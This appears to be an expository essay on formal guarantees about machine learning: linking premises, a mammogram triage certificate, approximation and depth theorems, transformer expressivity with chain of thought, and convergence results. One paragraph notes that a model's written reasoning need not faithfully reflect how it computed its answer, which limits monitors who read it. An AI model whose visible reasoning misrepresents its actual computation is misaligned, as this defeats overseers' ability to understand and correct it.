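# Formal Guarantees About Machine Learning and Trust in a Model's Behavior

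## What a formal guarantee says, and the steps from a theorem to trust

A formal guarantee about machine learning is a proved statement that a learning method or a trained model has some property whenever stated assumptions hold. Mathematicians have proved such statements about what neural networks can represent, where training leads, errors on new data, and how particular networks respond to whole ranges of inputs. The results also interest hospitals, engineers and regulators, who have to decide which models to use. Developers may cite proofs in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

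A proof is a strong reason to believe exactly what it proves. To conclude that a particular model will behave well in a particular hospital, we also need assumptions about data, software and people, and any of these could be false even though the theorem is true.

Most screening mammograms show no breast cancer, but radiologists still have to read them. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a network to pick out scans that could go unread, and gave it a statistical certificate that sets an upper limit on how common cancer is among the cases the network dismisses.

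### Models, training and data

A model here is a function. For a model that reads mammograms, the input is the brightness of every pixel, and the output is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the scan looks more like cancer. A neural network builds this function from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers that can be adjusted to change the network's function. The unit then adds the products and a constant, applies a fixed, simple function to the sum, and passes the result to units in the next layer.

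Training sets the weights. The developer collects examples, each a scan $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, and chooses a loss function $L$ that is large when the output is far from the answer. The training objective is the average loss over the $m$ examples:

$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$. The usual training algorithm, gradient descent, works out which small change to each weight would lower this number, makes the changes, and repeats.

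Nobody needs a network to score last year's scans, though. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on the next patient, and to say anything about it theorists suppose a data distribution $D$, a fixed probability law over scans and their answers. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook, treat every training example and every future case as an independent draw from $D$. The expected loss, or risk, is then

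$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(f_w(x), y)]$$

The independence assumption contains two claims. The first is that the draws are independent, so no example carries information about another. Mammograms violate this claim because a screening visit produces several images of the same person. The Canadian dataset that Shafie and colleagues used holds 26,988 images from 5,997 cases. Counting each image as a separate observation would have inflated the sample more than fourfold, so they counted cases instead and gave each case the score of its most suspicious image.

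The other claim is that all the draws come from the same distribution. It fails under distribution shift, when people use a model in situations that differ from those in which they trained or tested it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

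Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one training hospital and 1.2% of those from the other. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861, and a network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was correct more than 99.9% of the time for both. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at the third hospital as on its internal test data. When one rate was ten times the other, it did better on the internal test data but no better at the third hospital. The internal test accurately measured performance on the mixture of patients it sampled, but it did not predict performance on a different mixture.

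### If these assumptions hold, then this property holds

Every formal guarantee has this conditional form, and the mammogram certificate is simple enough to examine in full. In one test, Shafie and colleagues took a network trained on American and Australian scans and applied it to cases from Newfoundland and Labrador. They used a fifth of the Canadian cases to choose a threshold score, below which a case goes unread, and checked the result on the other 4,797. Of these, 621 (12.95%) fell below the threshold, and the published bound implies that exactly one of the 621 was a cancer.

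One in 621 is about 0.16%. Might the true rate be much higher, and the sample merely lucky? Suppose the true cancer rate among dismissed cases is $p$. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing at most one cancer among 621 is

$$(1-p)^{621} + 621\,p\,(1-p)^{620}$$

This chance shrinks as $p$ grows, and it reaches 1% when $p$ is about 1.06%. That value of $p$ is the certificate, called a Clopper–Pearson upper bound. If the dismissed cases are independent draws from one population, and if nobody used them to choose the threshold, then in at least 99% of samples a bound computed this way will be no lower than the true rate. The mathematics is beyond dispute, so a hospital's possible worries are whether those two assumptions hold and whether this is the right rate to bound.

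### What a guarantee quantifies over

Guarantees differ a great deal in strength, and the quickest way to see how is to look for the words "some", "most" and "all".

An approximation theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance, there is a network whose output stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the set. If the right verdict on a mammogram were such a function of its pixels, some network would compute it almost perfectly. A hospital would still have to check whether its own network was large enough and whether training had brought the weights close to the right ones. It would also have to check whether the pixels contain enough information to determine the verdict. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that overlapping tissue in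 dense breasts can mask a tumor. If the image lacks the necessary information, no choice of weights can recover it.

Under a typical convergence theorem, gradient descent approaches the lowest possible training loss if the shape of the loss meets certain conditions. The classic condition is convexity, which roughly means that the loss is shaped like a bowl, so every way down leads to the bottom. Petersen and Zech observe that the training loss of a neural network is typically not convex, so the hospital would need to know which conditions the theorem used and whether its network met them. Many convergence theorems are also asymptotic, meaning that they describe the limit of endless training and may not establish how close a finite run gets to it. Even if training reaches the lowest possible loss, that loss is measured on the archive, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will catch next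 year's cancers.

The mammogram certificate holds for most samples that could be drawn. The same is true of the generalization bounds of learning theory, which limit how far the risk can exceed the training loss, with high probability over the random draw of the data. To rely on the certificate, the hospital has to establish that its own patients resemble draws from the population behind the sample. It also cannot know whether its sample was among the 1% for which the guarantee fails. The guarantee covers dismissed cases as a group, so even if their overall cancer rate is below 1.06%, some recognizable kind of patient, such as women with dense breasts, could still have a much higher risk.

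Verification methods give guarantees with the strongest quantifier, "all". They prove that one trained network's output stays on the same side of the threshold for every input in some region, such as every image whose pixels each differ from a given mammogram's by no more than a small amount. The proof doesn't involve probability or a data distribution. Such proofs address a real problem, because changes to an image too slight for the eye to notice can flip a network's output. But if the network wrongly dismissed the original mammogram, the proof shows only that it would wrongly dismiss all the near copies as well. The hospital must find out separately whether the network was right about the original, and whether the differences that arise in practice, such as those caused by a new detector or a badly positioned breast, fall inside the region.

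### The linking premises

Anyone who trusts a model on the strength of a theorem is committed to four claims:

1. The theorem is true.
2. The real system meets the theorem's assumptions.
3. The proved property is the one that matters.
4. The conditions of use stay within the theorem's scope.

A proof shows only that the theorem is true. The other claims are linking premises, which are statements outside the theorem that someone has to establish separately before the theorem applies to anything.

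Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, divide a data analysis into steps at which trust can break down: turning a real-world goal into a goal for the data at hand, turning that into a mathematical problem, choosing an algorithm to solve it, and writing the code. They find that much research concentrates on whether the algorithm solves the mathematical problem, probably because that question has a fairly objective answer. They add that the assumptions behind a guarantee may fail in practice or be impossible to check.

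Small details of procedure can determine whether a system meets the assumptions. Shafie and colleagues' best Canadian result, which dismissed 19.74% of cases with a bound of 0.70%, comes from five networks. Each was trained on a different part of the Canadian data and scored only the cases held out from its own training. The bound describes the pooled scores, so applying it to any one network that a hospital could install requires an extra assumption. This is a good reason to prefer the higher figure of 1.06% from the test with a single network.

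The choice of property also matters. The certificate limits the share of cancers among dismissed cases, but a patient might reasonably care more about the share of all cancers that the network misses. If the true rate were at the 1.06% limit, 621 dismissed cases would contain six or seven cancers on average, out of 119 in the full set of 4,797 cases. The certificate therefore allows the network to miss about one cancer in eighteen, although it missed only one in 119 in the test. AUC, the most common measure of accuracy in this literature, has a similar weakness. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that it averages over thresholds that no screening programme would use. On the American and Australian data, the network of Shafie and colleagues had the lowest AUC of five variants, 0.714, but dismissed the most cases at the stricter of two targets for catching cancers. A theorem that guaranteed a high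 AUC would have favored a variant that dismissed fewer cases at that target.

Scope is the premise that weakens when a model is used in a new setting. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations and estimated that mammography networks had an average AUC of 0.890, with a confidence interval for that average of 0.858 to 0.915. The prediction interval for the next programme to adopt such a network was much wider, from 0.731 to 0.960, which spans mediocre and excellent performance, and they concluded that each programme has to validate locally. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) lists differences between hospitals in scanners, imaging protocols, technologists' habits, disease prevalence, patient populations, and conventions for writing reports.

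The labels treated as correct can change along with the images. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using data from four centers and seven expert annotators. A change of annotator accounted for an average loss of 7.4% in the overlap between the network's outline and the expert's, and a change of imaging center for 6.5%. Both figures varied enormously from case to case, so the averages are poor predictors of the effect of any particular change. Still, they suggest that measured performance could drop at a hospital that uses the same scanner but whose experts outline lesions differently.

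A theorem about a network can remain true while the system around the network fails. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the Mayo Clinic's monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms that it built and put into practice. Weekly runs of one algorithm, which processes magnetic resonance scans, fell to zero because staff had changed the text description of an image series and the software that routes scans no longer recognized it.

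### Knowing that, understanding why, and relying

A person who asks for grounds to trust a network may want to know that it behaves well, to understand why it does, or to have a justification for acting as if it will. It is easy to have one of these without another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why. Understanding requires a grasp of how things connect, usually as causes and effects. Feeling that one understands is not enough, because bad explanations produce that feeling too.

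Medicine relies largely on knowledge of the first sort. The Swedish MASAI trial, which *The Lancet* published in 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that screening missed and that surfaced before the next round numbered 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial's planners had agreed in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%. This is strong evidence that the arrangement works, and it required no theorem about the network or account of its weights. However, the evidence covers only that arrangement. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, so the result doesn't directly support leaving any of them unread.

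A theorem need not bring understanding either. The Clopper–Pearson bound depends only on the number of dismissed cases and the number of cancers among them, so the same counts from coin flips would give the same bound. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers models that agree with the phenomenon on every possible input. One such model could mirror the phenomenon's structure internally while another did not, and no measure of reliability would distinguish them. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that enough accuracy eventually amounts to understanding. Understanding is still useful in practice, since anyone who knew that the pneumonia network's scores partly tracked the hospital could have predicted trouble at a third hospital before testing it there.

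In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) adopts a definition of reliance as acting on the supposition that something will do a certain thing, which a person can do without reasons and even without noticing. Many philosophers hold that trust also requires something more, such as a belief in the other party's good will. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) discusses one account in which relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging what they ought to do. By that standard, a network is a poor candidate for trust. Ferrario prefers to treat trust as a property that reliance has to varying degrees, and that is high when a user can rely on a system appropriately with little monitoring.

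For a hospital, trust can be defined more simply as reliance based on reasons one can state. Philosophers who study the opacity of such systems disagree about whether those reasons must include an understanding of the network, but they must at least include the linking premises. A hospital that wanted to leave mammograms unread could cite the certificate, a threshold reset using its own patients' data, and a plan for noticing when the scanners change. But Shafie and colleagues caution against reading their certificate as a guarantee of future clinical safety, and they call for prospective studies before the method supports any real screening decision.

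## Approximation theorems: what a network could represent

A network can learn a task only if some choice of weights performs it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that for perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, some tasks have no such choice. The standard example is "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. Correct outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) require $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$, and a correct output for (0,0) requires $b\le 0$. Adding the two strict inequalities gives $w_1+w_2+b>-b\ge 0$, so the unit incorrectly outputs 1 for (1,1).

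A hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the input and the output, solves this problem. Each unit applies a fixed function, and a popular choice is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. With this choice, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ computes exclusive or. But there might have been other functions that networks with hidden layers couldn't represent, and their successes in the 1980s might have come from a lucky choice of problems. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) raised this possibility and ruled it out in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, as did Cybenko (1989) in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*.

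### The theorem and its quantifiers

Cybenko considered networks with one hidden layer of $N$ units, whose output is

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

Here $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is any continuous function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. The universal approximation theorem is that for every continuous function $f$ of $x$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, there are an $N$ and weights such that $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ for every such $x$.

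The choice of network depends on the function and the tolerance, so a different function or a tighter tolerance may require a different and much larger network. Cybenko put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

Hornik and colleagues proved the same result for functions $\sigma$ that may jump but never decrease. In Petersen and Zech's modern version, a continuous $\sigma$ works if and only if it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units cannot raise the degree. If $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree 3, for example, any sum of such units is a polynomial of degree at most 3.

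A yes-or-no verdict is discontinuous because it jumps at the boundary between the two answers. For such verdicts, Cybenko proved the weaker result that some network comes within $\varepsilon$ of the correct answer except on a set of inputs whose total volume is as small as one likes. The theorem does not restrict where that set lies, which would matter to a hospital that needed to know whether the errors fell on blank images or on images of small tumors.

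In a correction with the same title, Cybenko (1992) thanked Raymond Melton for finding an error in the proof of a lemma and supplying a valid argument, so the theorem still holds.

### Building the network and counting its units

For a function of one variable, we can write the network down. Suppose $f$ has slope at most 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. Cut the interval into 50 equal pieces, mark the value of $f$ at each of the 51 endpoints, and join the marks with straight lines. If $s_j$ is the slope of the line on piece $j$, counting from 0, then the resulting zigzag is

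$$G(x)=f(0)+s_0\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{49}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac{j}{50}\right)$$

Each unit is zero until $x$ reaches its breakpoint, and then changes the slope to the next required value. This takes 50 units. At a point a fraction $t$ of the way along a piece of width $h$, $f$ differs from its value at the left end by at most $th$ and from its value at the right end by at most $(1-t)h$, because its slope is at most 1. The straight line averages the two end values with weights $1-t$ and $t$, so the error is at most $2t(1-t)h$. This bound is largest in the middle, where it equals $h/2$. With $h=0.02$, the error is at most 0.01.

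Now suppose $f$ has ten inputs and never changes by more than the largest change in any one of them. A grid with 50 cells along each input and one stored value per cell again achieves an error of at most 0.01, but it has $50^{10}$ cells, or about $10^{17}$.

No cleverer construction could avoid needing such a large network for all such functions. We can instead divide each input's range into 49 parts, which gives $49^{10}$ cells, and put either a bump or a dent in the middle of each cell. The cells are just wide enough for each bump or dent to be slightly more than 0.01 high without making the function too steep. Two functions that differ in some cell are then more than 0.02 apart at its center, so no network can be within 0.01 of both. With two options for each cell, there are $2^{49^{10}}$ functions, and each needs a different network. Some of those networks therefore need at least $49^{10}$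 bits to store their weights, which is about 10,000 terabytes.

This argument concerns the number of bits, not the number of units. Petersen and Zech describe a specially designed $\sigma$ for which a network of fixed size can reach any tolerance. The digits of the weights must then hold the information, so a small number of units can be as misleading as a large one.

Cybenko wrote that his paper "focused only on existence" and suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". Practical networks succeed with far fewer, so the functions they approximate must have some structure that makes this possible. Petersen and Zech prove that networks can avoid needing so many terms for certain restricted classes, such as functions built up from simpler functions and functions whose inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface. Approximation theory cannot establish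 the linking premise that the correct reading of a mammogram, as a function of the image, belongs to one of these classes.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find suitable weights. In the one-variable construction, we already knew the target and calculated the weights from 51 exact values of $f$. A developer has only a limited number of examples, some of which may have wrong labels. The theorem gives no guarantee outside the interval either. Adding the unit $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ to the network changes nothing between 0 and 1, but beyond 1 it adds $c$ to the slope of the output, for any $c$ we choose.

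Networks that can approximate any function can also represent bad behavior. Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with $n$ hidden units can match any values at $n$ distinct inputs. So for an archive of medical scans, some network gives the right answer on every scan, another gives the wrong answer on every scan, and many others agree on the archive but disagree about next year's patients. The last case is an example of underspecification, in which many models satisfy the training objective equally well but behave differently on other inputs.

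### Polynomials are universal too

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval to any tolerance. Marshall Stone later generalized the theorem to many variables, and Hornik and colleagues used the generalized version in their proof for neural networks. Since polynomials and neural networks are both universal approximators, this property cannot explain why networks work better than polynomials for tasks such as reading mammograms.

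Defenders of the theorem can rightly point out that its purpose was to remove an objection. After Minsky and Papert, a skeptic could blame any failure of a neural network on its inability to represent the target. Hornik and colleagues concluded that failures must instead come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. This list is still useful for diagnosing a network that performs badly.

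But they also concluded that the successes of networks were not flukes but a reflection of universal approximation. The comparison with polynomials undermines that inference. Hornik (1991) again blurred the distinction between representing a function and learning it by writing that continuous mappings "can be learned" in the summary of a paper about approximation. Being able to represent a function is necessary but not sufficient for learning it.

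### What depth adds

Theorems about size can reveal differences between methods that are all universal approximators. The tent function $g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 on $[0,\tfrac12]$ and falls back to 0 on $[\tfrac12,1]$. Applying $g$ to its own output gives two tents, applying it again gives four, and $k$ applications give a sawtooth with $2^k$ straight pieces. Each application needs one hidden layer of two units, so a network with 20 hidden layers and 40 hidden units in total can produce 1,048,576 pieces.

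A network with a single hidden layer of $N$ ReLU units has at most $N+1$ straight pieces on a line, because each unit adds at most one bend. To approximate the sawtooth with error below ½ everywhere, the network must cross the height ½ at least as often as the sawtooth does, and each piece can cross it only once. It therefore needs at least 1,048,575 units to do what the deep network does with 40. A polynomial would need degree at least 1,048,576, because it cannot cross a given height more times than its degree.

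*Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks* (Matus Telgarsky, 2016) extended this idea to networks with several layers. It proved that for every $k$ there is a network with about $k^3$ narrow layers that no network with about $k$ layers can approximate unless it has on the order of $2^k$ units. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, 2016) showed that a single extra layer can be enough to create such a gap. A small network with two hidden layers can express a certain function of $d$ variables that no network with one hidden layer can approximate beyond a fixed accuracy unless its width grows exponentially with $d$.

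These results support preferring deep networks when the target function has many nested steps. They do not establish that useful targets resemble a sawtooth, or that training will produce such a function just because a deep network can represent it. The advantage comes from composition, which is not specific to neural networks. For example, repeatedly applying the polynomial $2x^2-1$ to its own output also produces a rapidly oscillating function from a few operations.

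### Transformers, with and without intermediate steps

Current language models are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each layer, an attention step computes a weighted average of information from other positions for each position in the sequence, and a small feedforward network then processes each result. To write text, the model produces one token, appends it to the input and runs again. The tokens it writes before its answer are its chain of thought.

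Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved a universal approximation theorem for transformers in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (2020). The theorem applies to sequences of a fixed length and allows the transformer to grow as the error tolerance shrinks. A more informative set of results fixes the transformer and lets the input grow, as happens when people give a finished model longer problems.

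*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results. Researchers replace each layer with a small circuit of logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote, and connect the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit's depth stays constant however long the input is. If the transformer stores its numbers with roughly $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$, one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. TC⁰ includes sorting and multiplication, but complexity theorists believe it excludes many tasks with a long series of dependent steps.

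A chain of thought removes this barrier if it is long enough. With a number of tokens proportional to $\log n$, a transformer remains within TC⁰. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that with polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine and uses the chain as its memory. Each token records one step of the computation, including the symbol written and the direction the machine moved. To read the memory, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. The theorem assumes an idealized form of attention that averages only over the highest-scoring tokens, whereas practical models give some weight to every token.

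In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) derived numerical limits on a single pass that experiments can check. One of their tasks is equivalent to tracking five cups through a list of $n$ shuffles, each made of an even number of swaps, with 60 possible final arrangements. Under a standard conjecture, the best accuracy of any fixed transformer that answers without a chain falls toward 1/60, or pure guessing, as the list grows. To show this, they disguise a given list as a random one by inserting random shuffles together with their reversals. A circuit that did noticeably better than chance on random lists could then solve every list by combining its answers to many disguised copies, and the conjecture rules that out.

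This limit applies to every setting of the weights, so using it doesn't require knowing which weights training produced. That is a major advantage over universal approximation, which guarantees only that some suitable network exists.

The experiments fit the prediction closely. Small transformers that wrote a chain tracked lists of up to 128 shuffles with an accuracy of 1.000. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with irrelevant tokens, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the chance rate of 1/60 (0.0167). However, the limit is asymptotic, and the length at which it takes effect depends on the network. Without a chain, accuracy collapsed at 16 shuffles for two-layer networks and at 64 for four-layer networks, while eight-layer networks still scored 0.886 at 64.

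He and colleagues also tried a different set of 60 operations for which a single pass can, in theory, achieve perfect accuracy. At length 128, the networks trained without a chain reached an accuracy of only 1/4, so training had not found the weights that make perfect accuracy possible.

He and colleagues also tested larger models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which scored at most 0.030 without a chain, even on lists of four shuffles. They count this as agreement with the theory, but the models did equally badly on the tasks whose theoretical ceiling is perfect accuracy. Four shuffles is also far fewer than the 30 or so that a small four-layer network could track in one pass. More likely, the larger models had never learned to track shuffles without writing out the steps.

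The conjecture behind the ceiling was still open when He and colleagues wrote in September 2026, and such conjectures can turn out to be false. For decades, theorists derived limits on algorithms from the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true. In October, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. Other limits on transformers need no conjecture. For example, if a transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits regardless of input length, its single-pass accuracy at deciding whether a random string contains an odd number of ones approaches ½ as the string grows.

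If the conjecture holds and a model reliably solves long problems like cup tracking, someone monitoring the model can infer that it uses the tokens it writes for part of the computation. But the theorems of He and colleagues do not require those tokens to be readable or to describe the model's reasoning faithfully, so a person could read the whole chain and still misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

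## Convergence theorems: where training ends up

Convergence theorems concern whether training reaches the suitable weights that approximation theorems prove exist. The simplest ones assume that the loss is convex.

### Convex losses

Write $f(w)$ for the training loss at weights $w$. Gradient descent repeats the update

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-h\,\nabla f(w_k)$$

where the gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction of steepest increase and $h$ is the step size. The loss is $L$-smooth if moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most $L$ times that distance. It is convex if its graph never dips below a tangent, and $\mu$-strongly convex if it also rises above every tangent at least as fast as a parabola with curvature $\mu$.

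If the loss has both smoothness and strong convexity, it has a single lowest point $w_*$. Petersen and Zech prove that with $h=1/L$,

$$\|w_k-w_*\|^2\le\left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\right)^k\|w_0-w_*\|^2$$

If $L$ is 100 times $\mu$, then 1,000 steps shrink the squared distance by a factor of more than 20,000. The guarantee holds for every finite $k$, so anyone who knows $\mu$, $L$ and roughly how far from the minimum training started can calculate when to stop.

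Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. With a constant step size, the weights end up fluctuating around the lowest point. They settle only if the steps shrink over time.

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the gap between the current loss and the minimum still shrinks at least in proportion to $1/k$, but the loss may have infinitely many lowest points. For example, if a linear model has output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and the only training example has input $(1,1)$ and target 2, the squared loss is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, which is zero everywhere on the line $w_1+w_2=2$.

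The gradient is $2(w_1+w_2-2)$ in both coordinates, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. Gradient descent therefore approaches (1,1) when it starts from (0,0), and (2.5, −0.5) when it starts from (3,0). With $h=0.1$, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.6, so after 20 steps both runs are within 0.0001 of these points. Both runs converge to models that give the right answer on the training example, but on the input (1,−1) the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 3.

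Petersen and Zech give the general rule for linear models. Gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest weights, plus the part of the starting point that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. Here the starting point (3,0) is the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). Training changes the first part to (1,1) and leaves the second alone, because the example provides no information about it.

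A developer can remove the dependence on the starting point by adding a small penalty $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss. With $\lambda=0.01$, both runs end near (0.995, 0.995) and output 0 on (1,−1). The result is now reproducible, but it may still be wrong, because the training example perfectly fits both adding the two inputs, which gives 0 on (1,−1), and doubling the first input, which gives 2.

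### Non-convex losses

Now drop convexity and keep only smoothness. With step size $1/L$, smoothness guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2/2L$. The total decrease over $T$ steps cannot exceed the gap between the initial loss and $f_*$, the lowest possible loss. Adding up the steps therefore gives

$$\min_{0\le k<T}\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2\le\frac{2L\,(f(w_0)-f_*)}{T}$$

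If $L=10$ and the initial gap is 1, then at some point within the first 200,000 steps the gradient has length at most 0.01. The loss there is nearly flat, but it may still be high.

Training can stall short of the minimum loss even in a network that only multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. This loss is zero at $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and at (−1,−1) but equals 1 halfway between them, so it is not convex. If training starts at (0.5, −0.5), the weights shrink toward (0,0), where the gradient is zero and the loss is still 1.

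That starting point is special because, when the steps are small, only points exactly on the line $b=-a$ lead to the origin. The origin is a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Jason Lee and colleagues, 2016) proved that with small enough steps, gradient descent from a random starting point avoids such saddles with probability 1. But this result is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the number of steps. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Simon Du and colleagues, 2017) constructed reasonable-looking functions on which gradient descent takes a number of steps exponential in the number of weights to get past the saddles.

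Even a true local minimum may have a high loss. Some theorists have argued that poor local minima become exponentially rare in large networks, by analogy with disordered magnets called spin glasses. Huang and Deng (2026) caution in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that nobody has verified the assumptions behind this analogy for practical networks. A rigorous result rules out poor local minima, but only for networks without nonlinear units, trained on squared loss. With more than three layers, even these networks can have saddles where the curvature doesn't reveal a direction that lowers the loss.

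The step-size condition also tends to fail in practice. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpest curvature of the loss typically rose during training until it was just above $2/h$, where the classical argument no longer guarantees that a step reduces the loss. The loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. So training often succeeds where this theorem doesn't apply, and that success needs another explanation.

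### Very wide networks

In 2018, theorists proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss on some non-convex problems. The proofs apply to networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models.

Let $e_i$ be the network's error on training example $x_i$, and use half the sum of squared errors as the loss. A small step changes the output on any input $x$ by approximately

$$-h\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,e_i,\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_w f_w(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_w(x')$$

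The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change that alters the output on one input also alters the output on another. If $K$ stays constant during training, each step multiplies the list of errors by $I-hK$, where $K$ now stands for the matrix of the kernel's values on all pairs of the $n$ training examples. If this matrix stretches every vector by a factor of at least $\lambda>0$ and the step size $h$ is small enough, each step multiplies the length of the error list by at most $1-h\lambda$, so all the errors go to zero.

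In an ordinary network, $K$ changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that this change disappears as the layers become infinitely wide. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of $m$ units, and its output is divided by $\sqrt m$ to keep it at a reasonable size. Moving one unit's weights by about $1/\sqrt m$ changes the output by about $1/m$, but moving all $m$ units this way changes it by about 1. A very wide network can therefore fit its data while each unit's weights barely move, so $K$ barely changes.

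Infinite networks don't exist, so the next step was to find a finite width that is enough. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Simon Du and colleagues, 2018) did so for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The inputs must have length 1, and no two may be parallel, which rules out duplicate examples with conflicting labels. The first-layer weights start at random and the output weights stay fixed. If the number of units is at least of order

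$$\frac{n^6}{\lambda^4\delta^3}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random start, gradient descent with small enough steps drives the training loss to zero at an exponential rate.

For the 26,988 mammograms in the Canadian dataset of Shafie and colleagues, $n^6$ is about $4\times10^{26}$, and dividing by $\lambda^4\delta^3$ makes the number even larger. Later proofs require much less width, so the sixth power is not a good reason to reject this whole line of work. Quynh Nguyen (2021) proved convergence for deep ReLU networks with a single wide layer, whose width grows only in proportion to $n$ under one method of setting the initial weights.

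A more serious limitation is that the theorem holds for any labels. If someone replaced every diagnosis in the archive with a coin flip, a wide enough network would still reach zero loss. A hospital therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether its network has learned anything about cancer.

### What a constant kernel leaves out

A feature is a quantity that a network's hidden units compute from the input, such as whether an image contains an edge or a cluster of bright specks. When $K$ is constant, the trained network's predictions depend on how similar inputs are to each other, and the random initial weights fix those similarities. Training adjusts how much each example counts, but it cannot make the network treat two scans as more alike because both contain a tumor.

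The constant-kernel limit omits much of what people value in deep learning. Developers often train a network on one large dataset and reuse its features for another task. Greg Yang and Edward Hu (2021), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, pointed out that this would be useless in the constant-kernel limit, because the first round of training would leave the features as random as they were before. They also showed that the infinite-width limit depends on how one scales the initial weights and step sizes as the width grows. With a different scaling, an infinitely wide network does learn features.

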